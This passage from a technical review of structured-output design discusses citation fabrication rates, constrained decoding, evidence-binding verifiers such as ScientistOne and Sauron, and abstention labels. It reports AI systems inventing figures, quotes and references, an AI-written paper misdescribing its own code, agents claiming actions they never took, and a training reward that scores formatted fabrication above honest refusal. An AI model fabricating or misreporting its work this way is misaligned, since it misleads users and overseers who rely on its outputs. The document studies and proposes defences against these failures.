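Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 citations by hand, including 35 unresolved ones. Of those 35, 16 (46%) were fabricated, four were real, and 15 remained uncertain. If 46% of Llama's unresolved citations were also fabricated, its fabrication rate would rise to about 63%. This estimate is rough because a sample of 35 is compatible with a share anywhere from 30% to 62%, and the share may differ between models. The program's other labels were mostly correct. Of the 32 citations it labeled "existing", 31 were real, and of the 33 it labeled "fabricated",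 29 were fabricated.

Ignoring the unresolved group can also make a useless change look like an improvement. When Qwen 2.5 14B was instructed not to claim access to its training documents, its fabricated share fell from 44.2% to 41.0%, but its existing share also fell, from 9.0% to 7.8%, and its unresolved share rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. These shifts are small enough to be chance, but the instruction could also have caused them, since models gave fewer DOIs under it and their references became harder to look up. Testers should therefore always report the unresolved share and check a random sample of it by hand.

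### Why the rates differ between studies

Naser asked ten commercial models for papers on 101 topics in four fields, and counted between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of each model's citations as hallucinated. Naser's program scored each citation from 0 to 100 on its title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the range to 9.3–23.8%, and the rate for all 69,557 citations from 41.7% to 17.4%. The lower threshold is probably better for counting fabrications, because a model with web search checked 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them real.

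The headline rates also seem to mix two tasks, recalling papers from memory and choosing them from a list. Naser found that 74.1% of citations were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for seminal ones. Both figures are well above the overall 41.7%, so the total must include easier prompts. In some prompts described in the appendix, the models chose five papers from a supplied list. Judging by the number of responses, each model answered about 600 of these, which would yield about 3,000 citations. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 in total, so its 11.4% may be a poor measure of how accurately it cites papers from memory.

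The lists also complicate Naser's most practical finding. Citations that a model repeated in at least two of three runs matched a real publication 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once. Real references probably recur more often than invented ones, but papers copied from the same list would recur too.

Five models appear in both Naser's study and the one by Topaz and colleagues. The table shows their fabrication or hallucination rates in percent:

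| Model | Naser, threshold 80 | Naser, threshold 65 | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 16.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4 | 18.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 | 43.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 | 32.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the worst of the five models in Naser's test and the best in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Refusals don't explain this, because Haiku fabricated only about 38% of the references it supplied to Topaz and colleagues. A more likely explanation is that Naser let the models name well-known papers on a broad topic, while Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to fit a particular passage. Naser also counts citations, while Topaz and colleagues count responses, and the two studies use different rules for matching titles. Zhao, Tang and Qian differ again by excluding unresolved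 citations. The rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but the difference between rates from two studies is meaningless.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a new schema has a true fabrication rate of p and the trials are independent, the probability that it produces no fabrications on 40 unanswerable items is (1 − p)^40. That is about 13% for a true rate of 5% and about 2% for a true rate of 9%. So if no fabrications are observed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 9%, the same interval Usman gives for models with no fabrications in 40 trials.

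The most common formula for error bars computes the standard error as √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed fabrication rate and n is the number of trials. It fails when r is zero, because the standard error is then zero too, as if 40 clean trials had proved that the system never fabricates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and standard statistics software can compute both. The Wilson interval was also one of the two best methods for small yes-or-no samples in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). With no observed fabrications, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 8.8% for 40 trials.

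To claim a fabrication rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean trials, because a system with a true rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of producing no fabrications in that many trials (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). The usual shortcut for the upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials, which gives 1% for 300. Both methods put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The 9% figure comes from a stricter, two-sided interval, and a Wilson interval that stays below 1% needs about 380 clean trials. If one trial contains a fabrication, the one-sided requirement rises from 299 trials to 473.

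Running ten items 30 times each doesn't provide 300 independent trials, because a model that fabricates on an item once will often do so again. Topaz and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole passages to compute their confidence intervals. Their overall rate was 55.4%, with an interval from 50.2% to 60.5%. If all 24,518 responses had been independent, the margin would have been about 0.6 points either way instead of about five.

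A tester needs about 200 unanswerable items for each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has cut the fabrication rate from 20% to 10%. Fewer are usually enough if both versions get the same items.

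## Designing an output schema that carries evidence

A new output format is one of the easiest changes to test against a baseline. A schema can require the model to give a page and a quotation with each figure, but those may be false. The designer therefore aims for a format that makes false records easy to catch.

### How constrained decoding works

Many such systems use JSON, a text format that writes each field as a name and a value, such as "value": 18.2. A model that has only read the schema in its prompt may still forget a bracket or add a sentence of explanation. Constrained decoding prevents this while the model is writing:

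1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters may come next at each point. Where a number belongs, for instance, the grammar might allow only a digit or a minus sign.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software masks every token that would break the grammar by setting its probability to zero.
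4. The software scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, and the next token comes from among them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the record is complete.

If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is

P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over all tokens u in A

The mask can change what the model answers as well as how it writes the answer. Suppose a report doesn't give Nordic revenue. Where the figure belongs, the model gives 80% probability to the word "not" (the start of "not disclosed"), 6% to null, and 14% to all the digits together. If the schema allows only numbers, the digits receive all of the probability and the model has to invent a figure. If the schema also allows null, null rises to 30% and the digits to 70%, so the model will still usually produce a figure even though it had put 86% on declining. Describing the schema in the prompt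 should help, because a model told that null is the permitted answer will probably favour it over "not".

A completed record is certain to have the right form only if the software enforces every part of the schema. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) cites earlier work showing that support for the more advanced schema features differs substantially between constrained-decoding tools. A model can also reach its output limit in the middle of a record. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had the providers of three commercial models enforce a schema on records drawn from 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid records rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The paper doesn't explain the remaining failures. Even with enforcement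 on, a developer should validate the finished output against the schema.

A record can fit its schema perfectly and still contain wrong values. In the benchmark's main test, 21 models read 5,000 short texts and filled in records, with the schema in the prompt. GPT-5.4 produced valid records 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were exactly right, and 48.6% of its records were entirely right. For Schematron-8B, a small model, the figures were 99.0%, 75.4% and 38.4%. Some of these errors are only differences in wording, since the scoring rejects "United States" where the answer key has "American". Others are plainly false. One meeting transcript gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", which passes schema validation.

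### A record for one figure

Suppose an invented company's report for the second quarter of 2026 contains these sentences on page 7: "Revenue in the Nordic countries was €18.2 million. In the second quarter of last year, revenue in the Nordic countries was €16.9 million." A correct record for the quarter's Nordic revenue could look like this:

```json
{
  "value": 18.2,
  "unit": "EUR million",
  "period": "2026-Q2",
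  "evidence_label": "stated",
  "source_id": "Q2-2026-p7",
  "quote": "Revenue in the Nordic countries was €18.2 million",
  "inputs": null,
  "formula": null
}
```

The schema fixes the type of each field. A few cross-field rules then determine which fields have to appear together:

- "Stated" demands a source and a quote, and the quote must contain the value.
- "Computed" demands inputs and a formula. Each input is itself a "stated" record.
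- "Not found" demands a null value.

For the growth in Nordic revenue, the label would be "computed", the inputs would be 18.2 and 16.9, and the formula would be (a − b)/b. Software can then calculate the 7.7%, so a small model never has to do the division.

A designer can build these rules into the grammar, but it is usually better to check them with ordinary code after the model has finished. If a model labels a figure "stated" and leaves the quote empty, the empty quote is a useful warning that the model may have no evidence. A grammar that requires a quote removes that warning, because the model has to write something.

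The following record passes all the rules and is false:

```json
{
  "value": 16.9,
  "unit": "EUR million",
  "period": "2026-Q2",
  "evidence_label": "stated",
  "source_id": "Q2-2026-p7",
  "quote": "revenue in the Nordic countries was €16.9 million",
  "inputs": null,
  "formula": null
}
```

The figure belongs to the previous year. The quote exactly matches words on page 7, so this record would pass a source check too, but the quote omits the start of the sentence, which contains the date. Software could reduce this risk by extending every quote to the full sentence before anyone judges whether it supports the value.

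A model could also make up both the figure and the quote. The cross-field rules would accept that record too, because they compare the fields only with one another, not with the report. A source check would reject it. The rules are useful mainly because they ensure that a record labelled "stated" contains something for the source check to look up.

### Choosing the fields

The evidence field should hold a locator such as "Q2-2026-p7" rather than free text. If a model writes "see the regional section" or "based on the company's accounts", a person has to work out what to open.

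The schema can let the model write any source identifier, or it can restrict the model to a closed list of the pages it received. With a closed list, constrained decoding prevents the model from citing a page that doesn't exist. But a model with no evidence will cite a real page instead. With an open field, it might have written "Q2-2026-p94" for a 40-page report, which would have exposed the fabrication. The closed list is still preferable if software also checks the quote against the cited page, because the list prevents harmless typing errors in identifiers and the quote check catches most wrong choices. The list needs a "no source" entry, or the model must choose a page even when none applies.

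Field order matters because the model writes from left to right. If the quote comes before the value, the model can copy the number from text it has just written. In the reverse order, it may choose a quote to fit a number it has already given. This argument rests on how generation works, so both orders are worth testing on the task at hand. In Singh and colleagues' paper, an example schema for judging whether two film directors have the same nationality puts the reasoning field after the yes-or-no answer. If the model fills in the fields in that order, the reasoning cannot affect the answer.

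Each claim should have its own evidence label. An answer that gives Nordic revenue, its growth and the reason for that growth might contain a stated figure, a computed one and a guess. A single label for the whole answer would be wrong for at least two of them, and a failed check would force the software to discard all three. Separate labels take more tokens, but they let the software reject the guess and keep the revenue figure.

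### Two systems that bind claims to evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that runs computing experiments and writes papers about them. Before the system writes a paper, a language model drafts an outline and tags every factual claim in it with a pointer to one item in the system's files, such as a line in the experiment log, an entry in a score file or a key in the bibliography.

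A program checks that every tagged item exists and that the reported score matches the best recorded run. The language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and rewrites the outline to drop or soften unsupported claims. After at most two rounds of this, the system either abandons the paper because too few claims have support or writes the full text. It tags the sentences again as it writes, and a last set of checks depends on the type of claim:

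| Type of claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Numerical | Code compares the number with the cited evidence. For a log line, it also searches three lines either side and allows a 5% difference |
| Citation | Code finds the entry in the bibliography, and a model judges whether the work's abstract supports the claim |
| Methodological | The system measures how far the wording overlaps with the cited part of the log |

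The system deletes claims with a missing or malformed tag, and rewrites or removes those that fail. Finally, it strips out all the tags, so readers of the finished paper can't use them to trace claims to the evidence.

In 15 papers the program extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to the log. Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures and found only two to four real mismatches. Most of the others came from faulty extraction, such as taking "80GB GPU" for an experimental result. Some of the 627 matches could also be wrong, because a number only had to resemble something near the cited line. With a 5% tolerance, a paper could report an accuracy of 90% when the log has 86%, and the program would still count it as a match.

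Meng and colleagues also audited the 15 papers alongside 60 from four other systems, all running on the same language model. They reran the submitted code for 12 papers per system, leaving out one task whose scores depend on the hardware. ScientistOne's reported scores held up in all 12 papers, and those of the other systems in 5 to 11. All 337 of ScientistOne's references existed, while 42 of DeepScientist's 201 did not. But all 159 references from Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 also existed, although its scores held up in only 5 of 12 papers. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 both take their references from database searches, which probably explains the absence of invented references better than the tags do.

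One false description got through ScientistOne's own checks. The paper presented a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Overlap in wording is a weak test for a claim about how a program works. The audit compares whole systems that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of tagging. Meng and colleagues also designed both the audit and the winning system.

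*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that uses evidence binding to grade the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tool calls. Sauron receives a list of criteria, the files the agent left behind and a log of everything the agent did. In one example, a user asked an agent to update a report on saving for a house, and one criterion was that the stored savings goal is $20,000.

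To mark this criterion as met, the grading model has to submit a claim with an evidence type and a locator. Here the claim is "the stored house-fund goal is $20,000", the evidence type is "state_value_match" and the locator is "budget.house_fund.goal". Each of the 12 evidence types requires its own kind of locator. A claim about the order of two actions needs exactly two different events from the log, and a claim that the agent's account contradicts the files needs a reference to both. Sauron rejects a submission with the wrong kind of locator before it examines the claim, much as the cross-field rules reject a "stated" figure without a quote.

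If the locator is acceptable, Sauron fetches the content from the original source rather than relying on the grading model's account of it. Ordinary code checks exact claims, such as the $20,000. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited content, without the grader's reasoning. Sauron returns rejected claims with a reason, and the grader can revise them. A verdict needs at least one verified claim. If the budget runs out first, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence is missing.

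The code check has at least one gap. For text values, it accepts any stored value that contains the expected text, so "paid" would match "unpaid".

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 tasks. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the criteria that the human judges considered unmet, and the judges agreed with 94% of its unmet verdicts. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest of the four other graders. Sauron and the judges disagreed on 65 criteria, and all but three of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. In a second test, of 637 pairs of task records, one version in each pair contained a planted fault, such as a claim of an action the agent never took. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of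 the clean versions.

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Without the log, F1 fell by 0.15. Without claim verification, F1 fell by only 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. Sending the exact claims to the model instead of to code made no difference. For a strong model, access to the right evidence mattered more than having its claims checked. But they ran these tests only with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the eight models they tested. The result may not hold for small models, which would probably submit more unsupported claims and judge them less reliably.

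Both systems use the type of claim to select the check, and the evidence label in the quarterly record can do the same. Software would search for the quote when the label is "stated" and redo the calculation when it is "computed". "Not found" is harder to verify because the figure could be anywhere in the report. Sauron checks every recorded call before accepting a claim that the agent never used a tool, since a search with no matches may have covered the wrong place. For the quarterly report, software could search every page for "Nordic" before accepting a null value, though it would miss a table that lists Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland separately.

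### Whether strict formats make answers worse

A strict schema may make a model's answers less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of getting formatted answers: enforcing a JSON mode, giving only formatting instructions, and having the model answer in ordinary prose and then convert the answer. The strict formats tended to hurt performance on tasks that needed reasoning. They could help with classification, where the model picks from fixed options, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a set of medical diagnosis questions. Answering in prose first gave nearly the same results as having no format at all, although Llama 3 8B lost a little accuracy through conversion errors.

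Later work pointed the other way. According to Tenckhoff and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark JSONSchemaBench found that constrained decoding can improve accuracy as well as speed. Their own experiment is more useful for anyone choosing a small model, because most of its 22 open models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The models extracted records from 995 invented workplace emails, such as support tickets and equipment loans. The table gives totals for all 22 under three of the five settings. The first and last columns count records, and the middle two count individual errors:

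| Setting | Fully correct records | Wrong or extra values | Missing values | Unusable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema enforced, not in the prompt | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Enforcement almost eliminated unusable records but didn't increase the number of correct ones. It did worst when the prompt didn't mention the schema, as expected if the mask was pushing the models towards answers they wouldn't otherwise have produced. Wrong values rose partly because they are counted only in usable records, and enforcement made more records usable.

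Results for individual models separate the two effects. With the schema only in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 14B got 433 of the 995 records fully right and produced almost no unusable ones. Enforcement reduced the correct records to 364, so it made the answers themselves worse. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from at most 205 correct records to 390, because it had often broken the format without enforcement. DeepSeek-R1 models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, and enforcement may have prevented that. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o doesn't normally write out its reasoning first, and its records with errors also increased under enforcement, from 473 to 555.

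Singh and colleagues found little effect either way. In their test on meeting transcripts, enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. An invalid record scores zero on that measure, so some of the improvement comes simply from having more valid records. Dividing each score by the share of valid records gives a rough accuracy for the valid ones alone:

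| Model | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 21.4% |

None of the three changed by as much as one point, though 115 transcripts are too few to rule out a small effect.

Scores on such benchmarks also depend on the accuracy of the answer keys. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in the keys of every existing structured-output dataset it examined. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their own text records still had errors after review, though they then corrected the ones they found. Because a faulty key affects a model's score both with and without enforcement, comparing the two settings is safer than relying on the absolute scores.

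Both 2026 benchmarks mainly test whether a model can find facts in a text and copy them into fields, so they provide little evidence about harder reasoning, where Tam and colleagues found the damage. For harder reasoning, it is safer to let the model work in prose first and fill in the record afterwards. For plain extraction with a very small model, the DeepSeek results support both putting the schema in the prompt and enforcing it. A larger model that already keeps to the format may do better without enforcement, with ordinary code rejecting the few records that fail validation.

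## Letting the model answer "unknown"

The record for Nordic revenue allowed a null value and the label "not found". In *PhantomFill*, Usman tested whether thirteen models actually use such an option. Nine were small open-weight models with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters.

### One question in three formats

The main test uses invented social-media posts on subjects like health and urban policy. Each post comes with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The model has to describe how people are reacting. It has nothing to base this on, so Usman counts any specific description as a fabrication.

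Every model answered in three formats. The first was a few sentences of prose. The second was a JSON record in which every field accepted an unknown label, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third was a JSON record without any such label, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. A program scored the records, and a language model judged the prose. The table gives the percentage of trials with a fabrication, from 40 trials per cell (53 for the two JSON formats with Opus 4.8):

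| Model | Prose | JSON with unknown label | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
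| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

Only the format changed between conditions, and GPT-5.5 shows its effect most clearly. It fabricated once in 40 trials when answering in prose, never when the format included an "unknown" label, and every time when the format lacked that label. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

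The form is only part of the problem for the small models, which fabricated in 65% to 100% of their prose answers. A developer who dropped the form would still get mostly fabrications. Adding the "unknown" label hardly helped. Six of the nine models fabricated in every trial, with or without the label. Gemma 4 e4B fabricated more often in the form with the label (92%) than in prose (65%), and the 95% confidence intervals for those rates don't overlap.

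GPT-5.5 is the only one of the four frontier models in which the label clearly reduced fabrication. Sonnet 4.6 fabricated in 90% of trials with or without the label, Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with it than in prose, and Opus 4.8 rarely fabricated in any format. The label also helped Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, which avoided fabrication in 40% of trials with it and in none without it. Usman therefore overstates the results in the abstract by writing that all nine open-weight models ignore the label and that it rescues only the frontier models.

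Some independent evidence suggests that the format alone can change an answer. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models to name one item from each of 31 categories, such as colours. Adding a request for JSON, without enforcing it, changed about half of the answers that a model consistently gave in chat. For example, Claude Fable 5 always chose cerulean in JSON but never in chat. However, only six of the 44 models shifted significantly when tested individually. The study also doesn't measure fabrication, because its questions have no wrong answers.

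### Enforcing the format and forbidding guesses

A small model might fail to use the label because it doesn't reliably follow a schema given only in the prompt. Usman therefore repeated the test with constrained decoding, which kept the label among the permitted tokens. The test covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 40 trials each (the total is 203 in the paper's text, but its table adds up to 200). All five models fabricated in every trial, and none ever used the label or null for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction.

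The models did use the label 12 times in a fourth field, for the level of controversy. A typical record gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted an invented reply and then reported insufficient evidence of controversy. Usman concludes that the models recognize the label but avoid it where using it would mean not giving an answer. Twelve cases, nine from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, are weak support for that conclusion, and the order or wording of the fields could also explain them. The test does show that making a label available isn't enough to make a small model use it. Because of hardware limits, it leaves out Gemma 4 26B, the one small model that had used the label fairly often.

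Usman also tried telling six models not to infer sentiment and to state when they had no reaction data. In the format without an unknown label, this made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4 went from fabricating every time to returning null in every field, and Opus 4.8 avoided fabricating with or without the instruction. With only ten trials per model, ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the test may have missed a modest effect. When the models answered in prose, the same instruction reduced fabrication from 39% to 4%, but those figures come from an earlier version of the task and aren't directly comparable.

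### Which fields attract inventions

The second set of items was support tickets with untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of the 20 trials in prose, none with the "unknown" label and all 20 without it. Without the label, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a fixed list, in all 20 records. It invented the list of complaints in three records and the customer's words in none. In the quote field, it wrote that no quote was available, so the abstract's claim that it "quotes customers it never heard" is wrong for the tickets.

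A model can add a disclaimer in a text field, but not in a field that accepts only numbers or a fixed list of moods. The analyst's revenue field is therefore probably as risky as the mood field, though Usman didn't test numbers.

Some of the invented moods, unlike the themes and quotes from unseen replies, are closer to inferences. GPT-5.5 called a customer "frustrated" when the ticket was high priority and the customer had already called three times, which is a reasonable guess. Usman's scoring counts that answer as a fabrication, but a schema with an evidence label could accept it as "inferred".

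The low rates for Haiku and Opus in the strictest format come mostly from refusals. Haiku answered all 40 posts with prose explaining why it couldn't fill in the form, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects a JSON record would crash on such an answer. For the support tickets, Opus instead returned valid JSON in a format it made up, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Developers can allow a short refusal record like this as an alternative to the normal one, so that the software can read the reason and continue.

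Sonnet 4.6 refused to fill in the form for any of the 20 tickets, although it had fabricated reactions to 90% of the posts. A model's result on one task therefore does not reliably predict its result on another.

*PhantomFill* is a single-author preprint, and its test items are generated from templates, in English, and cover only two domains. Usman reached the commercial models through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The contrast for GPT-5.5 between 0% and 100% is too large for chance to explain, but reproducing it on real documents would be useful.

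### Null, missing and filled

An unknown label is useful only if software can distinguish it from a failure. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extracting records from PDF files, distinguishes between fields that contain a value, fields that contain null, and fields that are missing from the output. It counts an omission when the document has a value but the field is missing, and a hallucination when the model supplies a value for a field that has none in the document.

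Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, score a missing field as if it were null. A model that leaves out a field therefore gets credit if the document has nothing to put there. Their benchmark includes scanned forms with many blanks, where they describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure. (Their company's own extraction product came first in the test.)

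Treating missing fields as null is convenient for scoring but risky in a working system. Null should mean that the model checked for a value and found none, but a field may be missing only because the model left it out by mistake or ran out of space. Singh and colleagues found that the small model GPT-OSS 20B returned only 85% of the expected fields, and that software couldn't parse 13% of its records. Software that read those gaps as "unknown" would count many failures as cautious answers.

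The simplest safeguard is to make a field both required and nullable. In JSON Schema, the usual language for such descriptions, the developer lists "value" among the required fields and defines it like this:

```json
"value": { "type": ["number", "null"] }
```

The model then has to include the field but can set it to null, and schema validation rejects a record that leaves it out.

Enforcing a large schema can reduce the share of valid records. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test with the providers' enforced output modes, that share fell from 51% to 37%. All the providers rejected the résumé schema, although 26 of 42 attempts had produced valid records when the schema was only in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model working from a prompt can skip a difficult part or write null, while an enforced grammar makes it continue through every mandatory field.

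Some developers handle missing values by giving the model a substitute to write. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a benchmark from Apple for extracting records from images, tell the model what to do when it can't find the value of a required field:

- Use the schema's default value if it has one.
- For a fixed list, use the first option.
- For text, write "#".
- For a number, write 0, or the nearest value the schema allows.
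- For a yes-or-no field, write false.

They used the same rules to create the reference answers. Their prompt tells the model not to hallucinate and treats these values as placeholders, but only "#" looks like one. If the list of moods begins with "positive", an unreadable mood becomes "positive", and the scoring program marks it correct. A missing Nordic revenue figure becomes 0, which a reader would take to mean that the company sold nothing there. Such placeholders are safe only if software can distinguish them from real values, which null already makes possible.

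Feng and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. Output that wasn't valid JSON earned −0.1. Valid JSON earned between 0 and 1, depending on how many fields matched the reference, with a 20% reduction if the record broke the schema. Under this rule, an honest refusal in prose scores worse than a correctly formatted record in which every value is false. Usman suspects that models make up values in forms because developers train them more strictly to follow a format than to admit ignorance. This reward is one published example of such training, but it isn't evidence of how GPT-5.5 was trained.

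### Checking the schema and asking whether an answer exists

The easiest remedy is a review rule for schemas. Usman proposes a program that flags every required field with a fixed list of values and no unknown label. Usman claims that it would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the paper, but it would have missed the six small models that fabricated in every trial even with the label present. The rule is still worth adopting because it takes little effort and a model like GPT-5.5 benefits greatly. It should also cover numbers and lists with a minimum length.

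A small model needs more help, and making it decide separately whether the question has an answer may provide that. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters a factual question and five retrieved passages. Constrained decoding forced each response into four fields: a decision ("answer" or "abstain"), the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. When the prompt instructed the models to abstain if no passage contained the answer, they answered at most 3% of the questions for which none did.

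These results differ sharply from those in *PhantomFill*, even though two of the three models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were tested in both studies. In Usman's test, both fabricated in every trial with the unknown label. The instruction to abstain can't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 4% of the questions in Setiawan's test even without it. The separate decision field may have helped. The questions also differ. A model can guess a crowd's mood from 12,400 likes but has no similar basis for guessing who sang a particular song. Nobody has yet tried both designs on the same questions, so a developer should test the decision field on their own task.

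The decision field doesn't protect against false evidence. Setiawan also took passages that contained the right answer, replaced it with a wrong one of the same type, and mixed each altered passage with four irrelevant ones. In one example, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer. With the same instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

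It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of abstention. The models had instructions to answer from the passages, and one passage did contain an answer. The answer would also pass a source check, because the name is in the cited text. An "unknown" label can only deal with missing evidence, so a developer has to protect against false evidence by controlling which sources the system may use.

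Setiawan also tested a second pass in which the model answered without passages. If the model was reasonably confident and the two answers disagreed, the system abstained. The answer rate on misleading questions fell to 13.3%, but the system also discarded many correct answers. This is unsurprising, because people give a small model passages when they don't trust its memory.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a different two-pass design for business documents that doesn't rely on memory. The first call prompts the model for the value of each field, and the model tends to produce something for all of them. The second prompts it to scan the document and list the relevant values it finds. If the first call returns Nordic revenue and the second doesn't list it, the system lowers its confidence in that figure. The design takes two calls per document, however many fields the schema has.

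### Blocking weakly supported answers

Software can also decide to abstain on the model's behalf. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines an instruction to abstain with a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate calculates a support deficit from three measurements between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P measures how much the answer overlaps with the one the model gives to a rephrased question. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate replaces the answer with "ABSTAIN" if S exceeds 0.55.

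Hintsanen tested the parts separately and together on 50 questions. Ten had a clear answer in the supplied text, and the correct response to the other 40 was to abstain. The table shows the percentage of questions that produced a hallucination:

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

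The table gives little support for Hintsanen's conclusion that a developer needs both parts. The gate added nothing for two of the models and improved GPT-3.5-turbo's result by one question. It also requires about 22 model calls per question.

The gate did worst when two supplied sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then consistently chose one side, and 70% of those questions ended in a hallucination. Hintsanen reports that A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even these minimums give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit. Consistency would be an equally poor signal for a small model that fills in "positive" every time.

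In a second test, GPT-3.5-turbo received 100 questions with no supplied text. It abstained on 62 with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. This is weaker evidence for the gate than it seems, because C is always zero when there is no text, so an answer can pass only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. A program could also have detected the empty text without calling a model.

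The instruction also led GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the combined system to each abstain on one of the ten answerable questions. With only ten questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If it is 10%, and one question in ten is unanswerable, the system gives up 90 answers per 1,000 questions to prevent at most 100 fabrications. That is a good trade for a loan decision but probably a bad one for a search assistant whose users check the results anyway.

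### Training models to abstain

Instructions and gates don't change the model. Researchers have also tried to train models to abstain, and they need a broad set of unanswerable questions to test whether this works. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets with over 35,000 such questions. The questions concern things nobody knows, rest on false premises, depend on opinion or recent events, or leave out necessary details. For example, a user states a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The datasets also contain answerable questions.

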